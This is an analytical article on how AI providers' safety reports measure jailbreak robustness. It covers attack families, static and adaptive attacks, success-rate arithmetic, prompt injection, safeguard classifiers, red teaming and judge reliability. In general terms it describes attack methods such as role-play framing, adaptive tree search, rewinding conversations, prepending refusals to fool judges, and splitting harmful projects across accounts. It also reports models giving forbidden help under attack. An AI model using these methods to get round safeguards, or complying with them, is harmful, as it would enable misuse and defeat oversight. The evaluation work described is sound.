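# Attack coverage in AI providers' safety evaluations and what it shows about robustness

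## What a robustness figure in a safety report measures

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop those models from helping with certain requests, like writing malware or explaining how to build weapons. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *provider safety report* that describes the model's risks and the tests the company's staff ran. Most companies call this report a system card or model card. It often includes a figure for robustness, which is how reliably the model keeps refusing when users try to get around the refusal.

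OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives a typical figure. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, citing offline tests and red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. The percentages can't by themselves support that claim, because they measure refusals on a particular set of prompts, while robustness also covers prompts that nobody has written yet.

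### Where refusals come from

Initial training on a huge body of text does not teach a model to refuse requests reliably, so developers add this behavior afterwards in safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as further training on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns linguistic cues that accompany refusals in the training data, including some unrelated to harm, which cause it to refuse harmless questions too. Xue and colleagues study these unnecessary refusals, but their account also suggests that if a refusal depends partly on how a request is worded, a harmful request worded differently may not trigger one.

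In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of doing this training: plain fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the network, does not reduce general ability, and responds to small corrective edits. No method achieved all three. Their models had only eight or nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, so the details may not carry over, but the researchers caution against treating any current method as a reliable defence.

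Companies also surround the main model with *safety classifiers*, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they flag. An input classifier screens the user's request, and an output classifier screens the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, which rates each stretch of output together with the conversation around it, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 as one layer among several, alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. The developer also chooses how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic set the boundary for Fable 5 so that it also blocks a band of harmless cybersecurity requests, which it calls a safety margin.

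A robustness figure can therefore describe the trained model alone or the model together with its classifiers. OpenAI attributes Astra's 91.5% to work on the model layer. A customer using the full system may get more protection than a test of the model alone would suggest, since a classifier can block what the model would have answered. But a good result for the full system does not show what happens once somebody gets past the classifier.

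### The harm and the way of asking

A *jailbreak* is an input built to get help that the model's safeguards should prevent. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a function $T$ that the attacker applies to a harmful request $P$, which the model would normally refuse. The attacker then sends $T(P)$ instead of $P$. The jailbreak succeeds if a *judge*, which may be a person or another model, decides that the answer fulfils the intent of $P$. Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the answer with $P$, not $T(P)$, because the transformation may completely hide the request's purpose.

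$P$ and $T$ can vary independently. The kind of harm in $P$ is its *hazard category*, such as cybercrime, weapons or self-harm. Transformations that work in the same way form an *attack family*. Xu and colleagues distinguish seven families by mechanism:

- searches steered by scores or gradients from the model
- small surface edits, such as reordering the text
- prompts that a second language model writes and refines
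- conversations that approach the goal over several turns
- attacks on a model's particular weak spots, such as a language it handles badly
- persuasion and other framing strategies
- mutations of stock prompts

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, treats hazards and attacks as separate dimensions because any of many attack mechanisms can be combined with any hazard.

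*Attack coverage* is the range of attack families, styles, languages and settings that an evaluation tries. Testing more hazard categories does not widen it. For example, a company that tests twenty hazard categories with plain requests and a single role-play attack has tried only two ways of asking.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, and the tester sends it unchanged to every model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the prompt based on the target's answers or what is known about its defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that this difference matters because an attacker who reads the replies can learn where the defence works and where it fails. Many families of attack include both kinds. For example, a role-play prompt from a public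 collection is static, but it becomes adaptive if someone rewrites the scene after each refusal.

### A forbidden recipe, from request to percentage

Suppose a company forbids its model from explaining how to bake a lemon tart. A tester asks for the recipe in plain words. The model declines, and the judge grades the answer as safe.

The tester then applies a role-play attack, putting the same question into a story about a pastry cook. The model writes a scene in which the cook bakes the tart, with quantities and an oven temperature. The judge sees the original request and the scene, and has to decide whether the model gave the forbidden help, which in this case it plainly did. If the scene had described only the smell of lemons, the model still would not have refused, but nobody could have baked a tart from its answer. Studies disagree about whether such an answer counts as a successful attack.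 Maple and colleagues found that "success" may mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a substantive attempt to respond, or that its answer fulfilled the hazardous purpose of the request.

Now let the tester repeat this with 200 forbidden recipes, each asked once plainly and once under attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce an answer which the judge grades as harmful. The *resilience gap* compares the two conditions:

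$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe-answer rate at baseline} - \text{safe-answer rate under attack}$$

Two imaginary models might come out like this:

| | Safe answers, plain request | Safe answers, under attack | Attack success rate | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 25% | 20 points |
| Model B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 25% | 5 points |

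Both models give 50 harmful answers under attack. The attack made a large difference to model A and a small one to model B, mostly because B already gave many harmful answers without it. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the model also gives few harmful answers when it isn't attacked. The gap can even be negative, meaning that the model gives fewer harmful answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this. The model may refuse any request written in the form of the attack, it may fail to interpret the rewritten request, or the judge may misclassify the answers. They also advise reading safety scores next to capability scores, since a system that never answers would get a perfect safety score.

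The attack success rate has a second common definition, and the difference can be large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that many studies count goals where others count attempts: a recipe counts as extracted if any one of up to $K$ answers contains it. If each independent try has probability $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success is

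$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the formula gives 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries against the same model. The percentage therefore depends on the *attempt budget*, the number of tries an attacker gets before the test counts the defence as having held. Nguyen and colleagues add that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, where the tries are not independent.

### Three claims that can rest on one figure

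In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues compare attack success rates with results from a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures describe what happened to the patients in the trial. Applying the figures to patients in general requires assuming that the trial's patients resemble them. Calling the treatment better also requires accepting three-year survival as the right measure, regardless of side effects or cost.

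A robustness figure can be used to make claims of increasing breadth. The narrowest is that *the model resists these prompts*. This claim covers one set of inputs, one system configuration and one judge, and a careful test establishes it, barring grading errors.

The next claim, that *the model resists this attack family*, requires the tested prompts to be a fair sample of what the family can produce. The tart test used one cook in one scene, but role-play can use many other characters and scenes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues similarly that, for attacks with adjustable settings, a rate from one setting is correct but incomplete without the spread across the variants.

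The strongest claim, and the one most readers care about, is that *the model resists a determined attacker*, someone who chooses the attack family, studies the refusals, revises and keeps trying. Testing more prompts of the same kind will not establish this, because an attack success rate is an average over attacks the tester chose, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a model always refuses under 99 attack families and always complies under the hundredth. Its average attack success rate across the families is 1%, but an attacker who finds the hundredth succeeds every time.

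Success rates against the same model can vary widely between attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Six static attacks, including encodings and a stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An adaptive attack, in which a second language model grew a tree of candidate prompts and pruned it according to the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

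The static and adaptive rates have different denominators, because a static attempt is one request put through one of six attacks, while an adaptive attempt is a whole search. But even if every static success had been on a different request, the six static attacks together would have succeeded on only about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Anyone who saw only the static figures would have thought both models were nearly unbreakable. The adaptive attacker was also modest, with no human expert and a search three levels deep.

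Resistance to one family of attacks also predicted resistance to another poorly. The tree search succeeded about as often against the newer Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8 (8.8% and 8.5%), but a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 3.0% of those to Opus 4.8. Part of that difference may come from the attacking model, because Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1.

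### The assumption in between

A reader can conclude from "the model refused these prompts" that "the model will withstand a determined attacker" only by assuming that the tested attacks represent future attacks in kind and effort. The value of a robustness figure depends on whether published testing justifies that assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write the assumption down as a threat model, which consists of a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. If testers leave these unstated, it is unclear what the percentage estimates.

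Many people who try to misuse a model probably copy attacks they find online, so a collection of known attacks may be a decent sample of what they try. A fixed set can also show change between models. The rise from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra is evidence that Astra handles OpenAI's test set better. It is much weaker evidence of how Astra would handle new attacks written after release by someone who has seen what it refuses. OpenAI also reports fresh red teaming with its latest internal attackers, which bears more directly on that case.

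In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) take worst-case robustness to mean robustness to the strongest possible attacker. They used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A single reliable jailbreak is enough to disprove a claim of worst-case robustness, but failed attacks can't prove one, because no test can run the strongest possible attacker.

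How far the assumption holds in a given case depends on what the company tried, and no common rule settles that, so two companies can report the same percentage after running quite different tests. "Extended safety evaluation" is a convenient name for whatever a provider tests beyond plain harmful requests, such as jailbreaks, long conversations and red teaming. It has no standard procedure, list of attacks or pass mark. For its GPT-5.2 model, OpenAI described applying jailbreak techniques to base prompts across harm categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions "new, higher-difficulty assessments" among its safeguard tests. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers five principles as guidance for such work. Xu and colleagues call evaluations across the field fragmented,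 often without standard benchmarks or reproducible protocols.

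## What providers' reports test

In December 2025, OpenAI still measured GPT-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks by adapting StrongREJECT, a public academic benchmark that combines forbidden requests with jailbreaks already in circulation. Nine months later, the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described quite different tests, which included attacks written by other AI models, attackers that changed strategy during a conversation, and attempts by outside firms to break the finished product.

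OpenAI and Anthropic no longer test their models only against well-known attacks, as critics often say AI companies do. That criticism was fair for the StrongREJECT test. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers an automated attacker and outside testers. However, OpenAI's published jailbreak percentages for Astra come mostly from attacks aimed at older models, and the company discloses very little about which kinds of attack it tried.

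### How StrongREJECT wore out

To test GPT-5.2, OpenAI's staff inserted known jailbreaks into examples from their existing tests for disallowed content. They then ran the model's answers through the same graders that they used for requests without jailbreaks.

By then OpenAI's models handled most of these prompts easily, so OpenAI removed every example on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. It called the unfiltered set "highly saturated", meaning that the models were all so near the top that their scores barely differed.

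Filtering makes the test informative again, but it changes what the score means. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and every model handles 900 of them safely. A model that fails on 30 of the remaining 100 scores 97% on the full set and 70% on the filtered one. Readers can't compare the 70% with a score from a company that filtered differently or didn't filter at all.

Even the filtered test gave unclear results. The slower "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor, but the faster "instant" version did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the instant version's errors to the graders.

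OpenAI's older tests of plain harmful requests had also become saturated, so the company built a harder set from conversations that resemble difficult real ones. Its August 2025 card for GPT-5 described this set as multilingual and "highly multiturn". For Astra, OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack on AI agents, because recent models had saturated those too. The company warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, so readers can't use them to work out how much harder its models have become to jailbreak over several years.

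### The fixed set behind the 91.5%

StrongREJECT's successor in the Astra card is also a static test. It consists of a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of these attackers was GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system. The testers ran the set without the production safeguards, so the results describe the trained model alone. OpenAI later added two cheaper siblings, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same table. The figures are the percentage of attacks that each model refused:

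| Hazard | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The two figures in OpenAI's announcement, 59% and 91.5%, come from the bottom row. Cybersecurity is Astra's weakest category here and shows the smallest gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. In high-risk biology, refusals rose from 5.8% to 97.3%.

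These gains probably overstate the improvement because of how OpenAI built the set. Two equally good models might each give in to 5% of attacks, with no connection between the attacks that beat one and those that beat the other. On a set made up only of attacks that beat the older model, the older model would refuse none and the newer one would refuse 95%. OpenAI's set is less extreme, since Sol still refused more than half of the cybersecurity prompts. But the prompts were meant to beat models like Sol, and OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent how those models perform in real traffic.

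The same problem makes it hard to compare the older models with each other. Sol refused fewer of the high-risk biology attacks than GPT-5.5 Thinking did, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two don't overlap. Sol may have been easier to jailbreak, or the attackers may have spent more of their effort on it.

This objection doesn't apply to Astra's own scores. But OpenAI trained Astra on attacks from some of its attacker models, so high scores might only show that Astra had learned to recognise patterns in those models' attacks. To check, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from a *held-out attacker*, whose output it had not used to generate training data. This is an improvement on StrongREJECT, because anyone could train a model against StrongREJECT's jailbreaks.

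The table combines the results for the two halves. In cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the held-out attacks if its failures fell evenly on both halves, but only 83% if they all fell on the held-out half. OpenAI no doubt knows which figure is closer to the truth, and could have reported the held-out results separately by adding one column.

The set is also fairly small. OpenAI doesn't give its size next to the results, but the confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be with 400 prompts per category. If so, Astra's 8.5% failure rate in cybersecurity means it failed on about 34 prompts.

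In the table, Luna refused more cybersecurity attacks than GPT-6 Sol, even though it is the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Attackers that read the replies

OpenAI's other jailbreak test of the bare model uses adaptive, multi-turn attackers derived from its internal red teaming. Graders score the model's responses on whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

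For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. OpenAI plots the result against the attacker's budget, which is more useful than a single percentage because readers can pick the budget that matches the attacker they worry about. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI regards this as promising evidence that the robustness generalises, because it had held these attackers out of training and they were "quite different" from the ones it trained against.

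The multi-turn jailbreak test may be gaining prominence relative to the static test. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update for the two cheaper models, has a separate heading for the multi-turn test but none for the static test.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 instead covers single-turn requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, as well as multi-turn tests. The range of harms and languages is wide, but it adds no attack families.

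Anthropic ran a test more relevant to a determined attacker, in which an automated adversary could make up to 400 calls and rewind the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, a refusal stays in the transcript, and the model sees it at every later turn. An attacker who can rewind goes back to a point before the refusal and tries a different continuation, so the model no longer sees the refusal and the attacker has only used up some of its calls. Many chat products let ordinary users do something similar by editing an earlier message and continuing from there.

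The outside organisations Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports no jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less severe ones.

The reports don't show which company's attackers tried harder, because they give effort in units that don't convert at a fixed rate. OpenAI's multi-turn test counts attempts, while Anthropic's automated attacker has a limit on calls. Human attackers' effort is measured in hours, and OpenAI gives the size of one part of its automated red teaming in hours of chip time. An attempt might take two messages or thirty. Four hundred calls might cover forty conversations of ten turns, or one conversation with hundreds of rewinds.

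### When the attacker isn't the user

Both companies also test for *prompt injection*, and the results are easy to mistake for jailbreak figures. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Someone else hides an instruction in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads it on the user's behalf may obey, for instance by sending out private data. OpenAI also tests a direct form, in which the user tries to override instructions from the model's developer that should take priority.

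Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of attacks in the direct injection test, which OpenAI also considers saturated.

Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, got a less favorable result for Astra when it ran 1,810 selected attacks against a version with safeguards enabled. In the test scenarios, the agent wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

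Much of the distance between 99.79% and 8.5% comes from the counting. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt:

$$1-(1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.006.$$

Conversely, OpenAI's internal failure rate of 0.21% would grow to about 3% over 15 attempts. Both conversions are approximate because real scenarios differ in difficulty. Still, they suggest that Gray Swan's attacks were perhaps three times as effective per attempt as OpenAI's own, even though the raw percentages differ by a factor of forty.

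Gray Swan took its attacks from rounds of its testing arena held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release. So the 8.5% measures how well Astra, with its safeguards, resists injections that already existed. It doesn't measure how Astra responds to users who want its help doing harm.

### The model alone and the system people use

Astra's jailbreak percentages come from tests of the bare model, which customers never use. Pre-release testing of Astra's successor shows why the bare model is still worth testing.

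OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before releasing it on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade DNA-synthesis companies' order screening. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with the production safeguards on, but an early variant with the biology classifiers off refused 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models, tested in the same way, had refused 100%.

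Testing only the complete system would have given 100% for both the old and new models. It would have missed that the new model had almost stopped refusing requests on its own, because the classifiers still blocked them. After SecureBio raised the matter, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second layer of protection because an attacker may jailbreak the classifiers, and because OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers.

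In some of its failures, the early variant swapped the dangerous genetic sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but that the user could still apply the help to a harmful sequence.

GPT-6.2 had another problem. OpenAI admitted in its card that jailbreak resistance had regressed, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, and responded by adjusting where the models refuse high-risk requests. In September the company had called Astra its most robust frontier model to date, but the next version, about ten weeks later, was less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI deserves credit for running tests that caught the regression and for publishing the result. Still, a robustness figure for one version is a poor guide to the next, even from the same company.

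GPT-5.6 is the opposite case, a weak model surrounded by strong safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI called the safeguards for that launch "our most robust yet". The table it published two months later shows that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks. The two statements are compatible because, as OpenAI explains, it had improved the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6 and then invested further in the model itself for Astra.

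A provider can also deploy the same model as more than one system. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of the model without safeguards would apply to both, but a test of Fable with its safeguards would not apply to Mythos.

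Astra comes in several configurations too. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk and loosens the safeguards for approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is usable, for ordinary users and 92% under Daybreak. A robustness figure for the ordinary configuration is therefore little evidence of robustness against an attacker who has taken over a defender's account.

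### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI attacked Astra with its safeguards on, but the card describes these attacks in a separate chapter that gives few percentages.

The safeguards work in stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the response with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For higher-risk uses, more classifiers monitor the numerical activity inside the main model while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check finishes.

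OpenAI's automated red team attacked the model and these safeguards together. It focused on *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work across many forbidden requests, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it for new questions. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find.

The red-teamers had advantages that outsiders lack. They could read the model's private reasoning and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce, and they had a great deal of computing power. One measured part of the work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the attacking models.

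The red team used three methods. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions, and previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit writing. It also tried systematic variations on established attacks, which produced no successful exploits. But when it searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then put mitigations in place and continued testing them.

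The old attacks and their variants failed but the new ones worked, which may be the card's most informative result about future attackers. Privileged access made the team's search easier, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. It is hard to judge how much longer, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many new jailbreaks the team found, how widely they applied, or how much effort each took.

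Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system, combining human experts with automated methods. OpenAI gave them what it calls grey-box access, in which testers learn at which stage the safeguards blocked an attempt. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model competent enough to be useful. A jailbreak that produced forbidden but clumsy answers could fail the second requirement, so the result does not show that the testers found no jailbreaks at all.

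SecureBio also tested the safeguarded Astra on BioTIER, a set of hazardous and harmless biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless questions, down from 99%.

With all its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the questions in SecureBio's test of ordinary refusal. The bare model refused more than 97% of biology requests that attacker models had specially written to get past it. The first figure is probably lower because SecureBio decided independently which requests a model should refuse, and its criteria differ from OpenAI's policy. The two tests also used different questions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that answers that don't count as refusals vary a good deal in how risky they are. These differences don't make either number wrong, but they do mean that a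 reader can't subtract one from the other to find out what the safeguards contribute.

### What OpenAI leaves out

The table below sets out what OpenAI discloses about its main robustness tests of Astra.

| Test and attacker | Hazards | Attack families and languages | Budget | Production safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak set, written by attacker models | Biology, violence, cybersecurity | Not stated | Fixed prompts | Off |
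| Multi-turn jailbreaks, by adaptive attackers | Not stated | Not stated | $n$ attempts, plotted | Off |
| Prompt injection, by Gray Swan | Data theft and destruction, system compromise, unauthorised payments | Indirect injection; languages not stated | 1, 10 or 15 attempts | On |
| Automated red teaming, by OpenAI | Biology, cybersecurity | Old attacks, variations and new methods, none named | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | On |
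| Outside red teaming, by four private organisations | Cybersecurity; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On |

Providers may have tested some of what is marked "not stated", but some gaps are certain because they follow from a test's design. The fixed set can't contain an attack that somebody revised after reading Astra's refusals, and it doesn't cover fraud, self-harm or sexual content. OpenAI tests some of those hazards elsewhere, for example with simulated users who hold long and deliberately difficult conversations about mental health and self-harm, and with forbidden requests that combine text and images. But it gives no jailbreak success rate for them.

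OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its attacker models used role-play, persuasion, encodings, foreign languages or stylistic changes such as putting a request into verse. They may have tried all of these. An automated attacker that is free to choose its methods will probably try role-play and persuasion, which are common and need no special skill. It is less likely to try every unusual style, because once one approach works, it has little reason to switch.

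Language coverage is just as unclear. OpenAI described its production benchmarks for GPT-5 as multilingual, and Anthropic reports seven languages for its single-turn requests. Neither description shows whether anyone tried to jailbreak Astra in Hindi, for example. Results on plain requests in a language don't show how a model responds to a role-play attack in that language.

OpenAI's list of cybersecurity threats includes users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across sessions and accounts, and attackers who take over a trusted customer's identity. OpenAI says its red teaming covered sustained interactions, but it reports no separate finding for work divided between accounts or for stolen identities. Safeguards that examine one conversation at a time would be weakest against projects split across conversations. OpenAI has worked on safeguards that connect several conversations,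 so its staff have presumably tested them somehow.

Providers have good reasons to leave some details out of their reports. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, and even a hint about which family of attacks succeeded could save an attacker time. These reasons apply much less to a list of the families that testers tried, without prompts or success rates, and even less to a list of the languages they tested in.

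### Do companies try only well-known attacks?

The charge that providers test only "well-known" attacks is out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, if "well-known" means public jailbreaks that anyone can copy. OpenAI uses attacker models to write its test prompts, and it has searched for new techniques and found some. Anthropic gives an automated attacker hundreds of calls. Both companies also let outsiders attack their models. The charge does fit OpenAI's earlier testing of GPT-5.2, which used a list of old prompts.

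A narrower version of the charge still holds. OpenAI's most precise figures come from attacks that already existed in some form. Attacker models wrote the fixed set to beat Astra's predecessors, and Gray Swan collected its injections months before Astra came out. The search for new techniques bears most directly on future attackers, but OpenAI describes it in a few sentences and gives no rate. The multi-turn test is the main exception, since it has both a budget and held-out attackers. Its value as evidence, however, depends on how much those attackers differed from the ones OpenAI used in training. OpenAI calls them "quite different" but doesn't describe the attack families, so nobody outside the company can check.

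These findings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish unusually long reports. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may not have run the same tests or left out the same ones.

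## How grading and averaging turn answers into one percentage

A figure such as Astra's 91.5% summarizes several hundred written answers. A judge marks each answer as safe or harmful, and the tester averages the marks. Either step can change the percentage by more than the real difference between two models.

### Keyword matching

Early jailbreak studies often graded answers with a simple text search. An attack counted as a success if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". This method takes almost no compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but many answers neither refuse nor give any useful help, and it counts those as successes too.

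*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on each of four older models, using 200 harmful requests. Five graduate students graded the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. One attack disguises the request as a programming task with encrypted text. Against Meta's Llama 2, this attack had a success rate of 88.0% when graded by keyword matching and 9.5% when graded by the students. Weak models struggle to decode the disguised request, so they often answer a different question without refusing.

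The students counted an answer as successful only if it was relevant, detailed and correct. If the forbidden request were for a lemon tart recipe, an onion tart recipe would be irrelevant, "prepare the ingredients, combine them and bake" would lack detail, and a recipe with salt in place of sugar would be incorrect.

Liu and colleagues also ran six other automated graders on these answers. The table gives each grader's average over the twenty combinations of model and attack.

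| Grader | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.0% |
| **Graduate students** | **11.1%** |
| Scoring prompt from the PAIR attack | 14.6% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | 21.1% |
| Classifier from the HarmBench benchmark | 35.9% |
| GPT-4-based harm score | 38.6% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 39.4% |
| Keyword matching | 70.0% |

The moderation filter's result is probably so low because the filter looks for objectionable content in general. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

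Some of the overcounting comes from a looser definition of success. A grader that marks every willing answer as harmful measures the model's willingness to help. A developer may want to know this, because if a model tries to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong, the next version might get it right. But the rate of willing answers is a poor estimate of how often attackers get something they can use.

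### One model as judge

Most testers now use a language model to judge the answers, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general model given grading instructions.

Jailbreaks make answers hard to grade because they distort the answers as well as the requests. Many push the model to open agreeably, and a judge that gives weight to "Sure, here is the recipe" will count the answer as a successful attack even if the rest contains nothing useful. Others fill the answer with dialogue or code, which can make it harder for the judge to pick out the part that matters.

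Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, excluding explicit refusals. They labelled 73 of the answers (22%) as successful jailbreaks, then tested graders from earlier studies on the same set. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark caught nearly every success but also flagged most of the failures. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 305 answers, which would make the attack success rate 92%. StrongREJECT's rubric missed about three quarters of the successes and would have put the rate at about 8%.

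A grader built on Llama Guard detected none of the successful attacks in this set, yet its verdicts were correct 78% of the time because 78% of the attacks had failed. A grader's accuracy therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many successful attacks the grader detects and how many failed ones it wrongly flags.

Mu later had a newer model apply StrongREJECT's rubric to the same 330 answers, and its accuracy was 93%, compared with 81% in the test by Huang and colleagues. So a report that names its rubric but not the model applying it leaves out something important. The best of the six graders in Mu's comparison splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each one. It wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set as successful.

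Judges can also miss harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models with grading instructions caught between 6% and 65%. Gao then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers that these three models had graded correctly, without changing the rest, and between 39% and 88% of the verdicts flipped to safe. The added sentence had little effect on the trained classifier. Larger judges may do better than Gao's, which had at most seven billion parameters and used untuned prompts.

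Franco read a sample of the answers that all five judges in the study of Anthropic's models had confirmed as harmful. Roughly a fifth of the sample opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A judge that reads only the opening will misgrade these answers.

Automated graders can undercount breaches in larger systems too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator found 494 breaches in 618 responses, where the automated graders had found 402. The sample deliberately overrepresented the hardest cases, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses, and the human count reflects only one person's judgment.

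A tester can also accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, used three automated graders and counted an attack as successful only if all three judged it so. Compared with 600 human labels, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, and it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and a third of those in biology.

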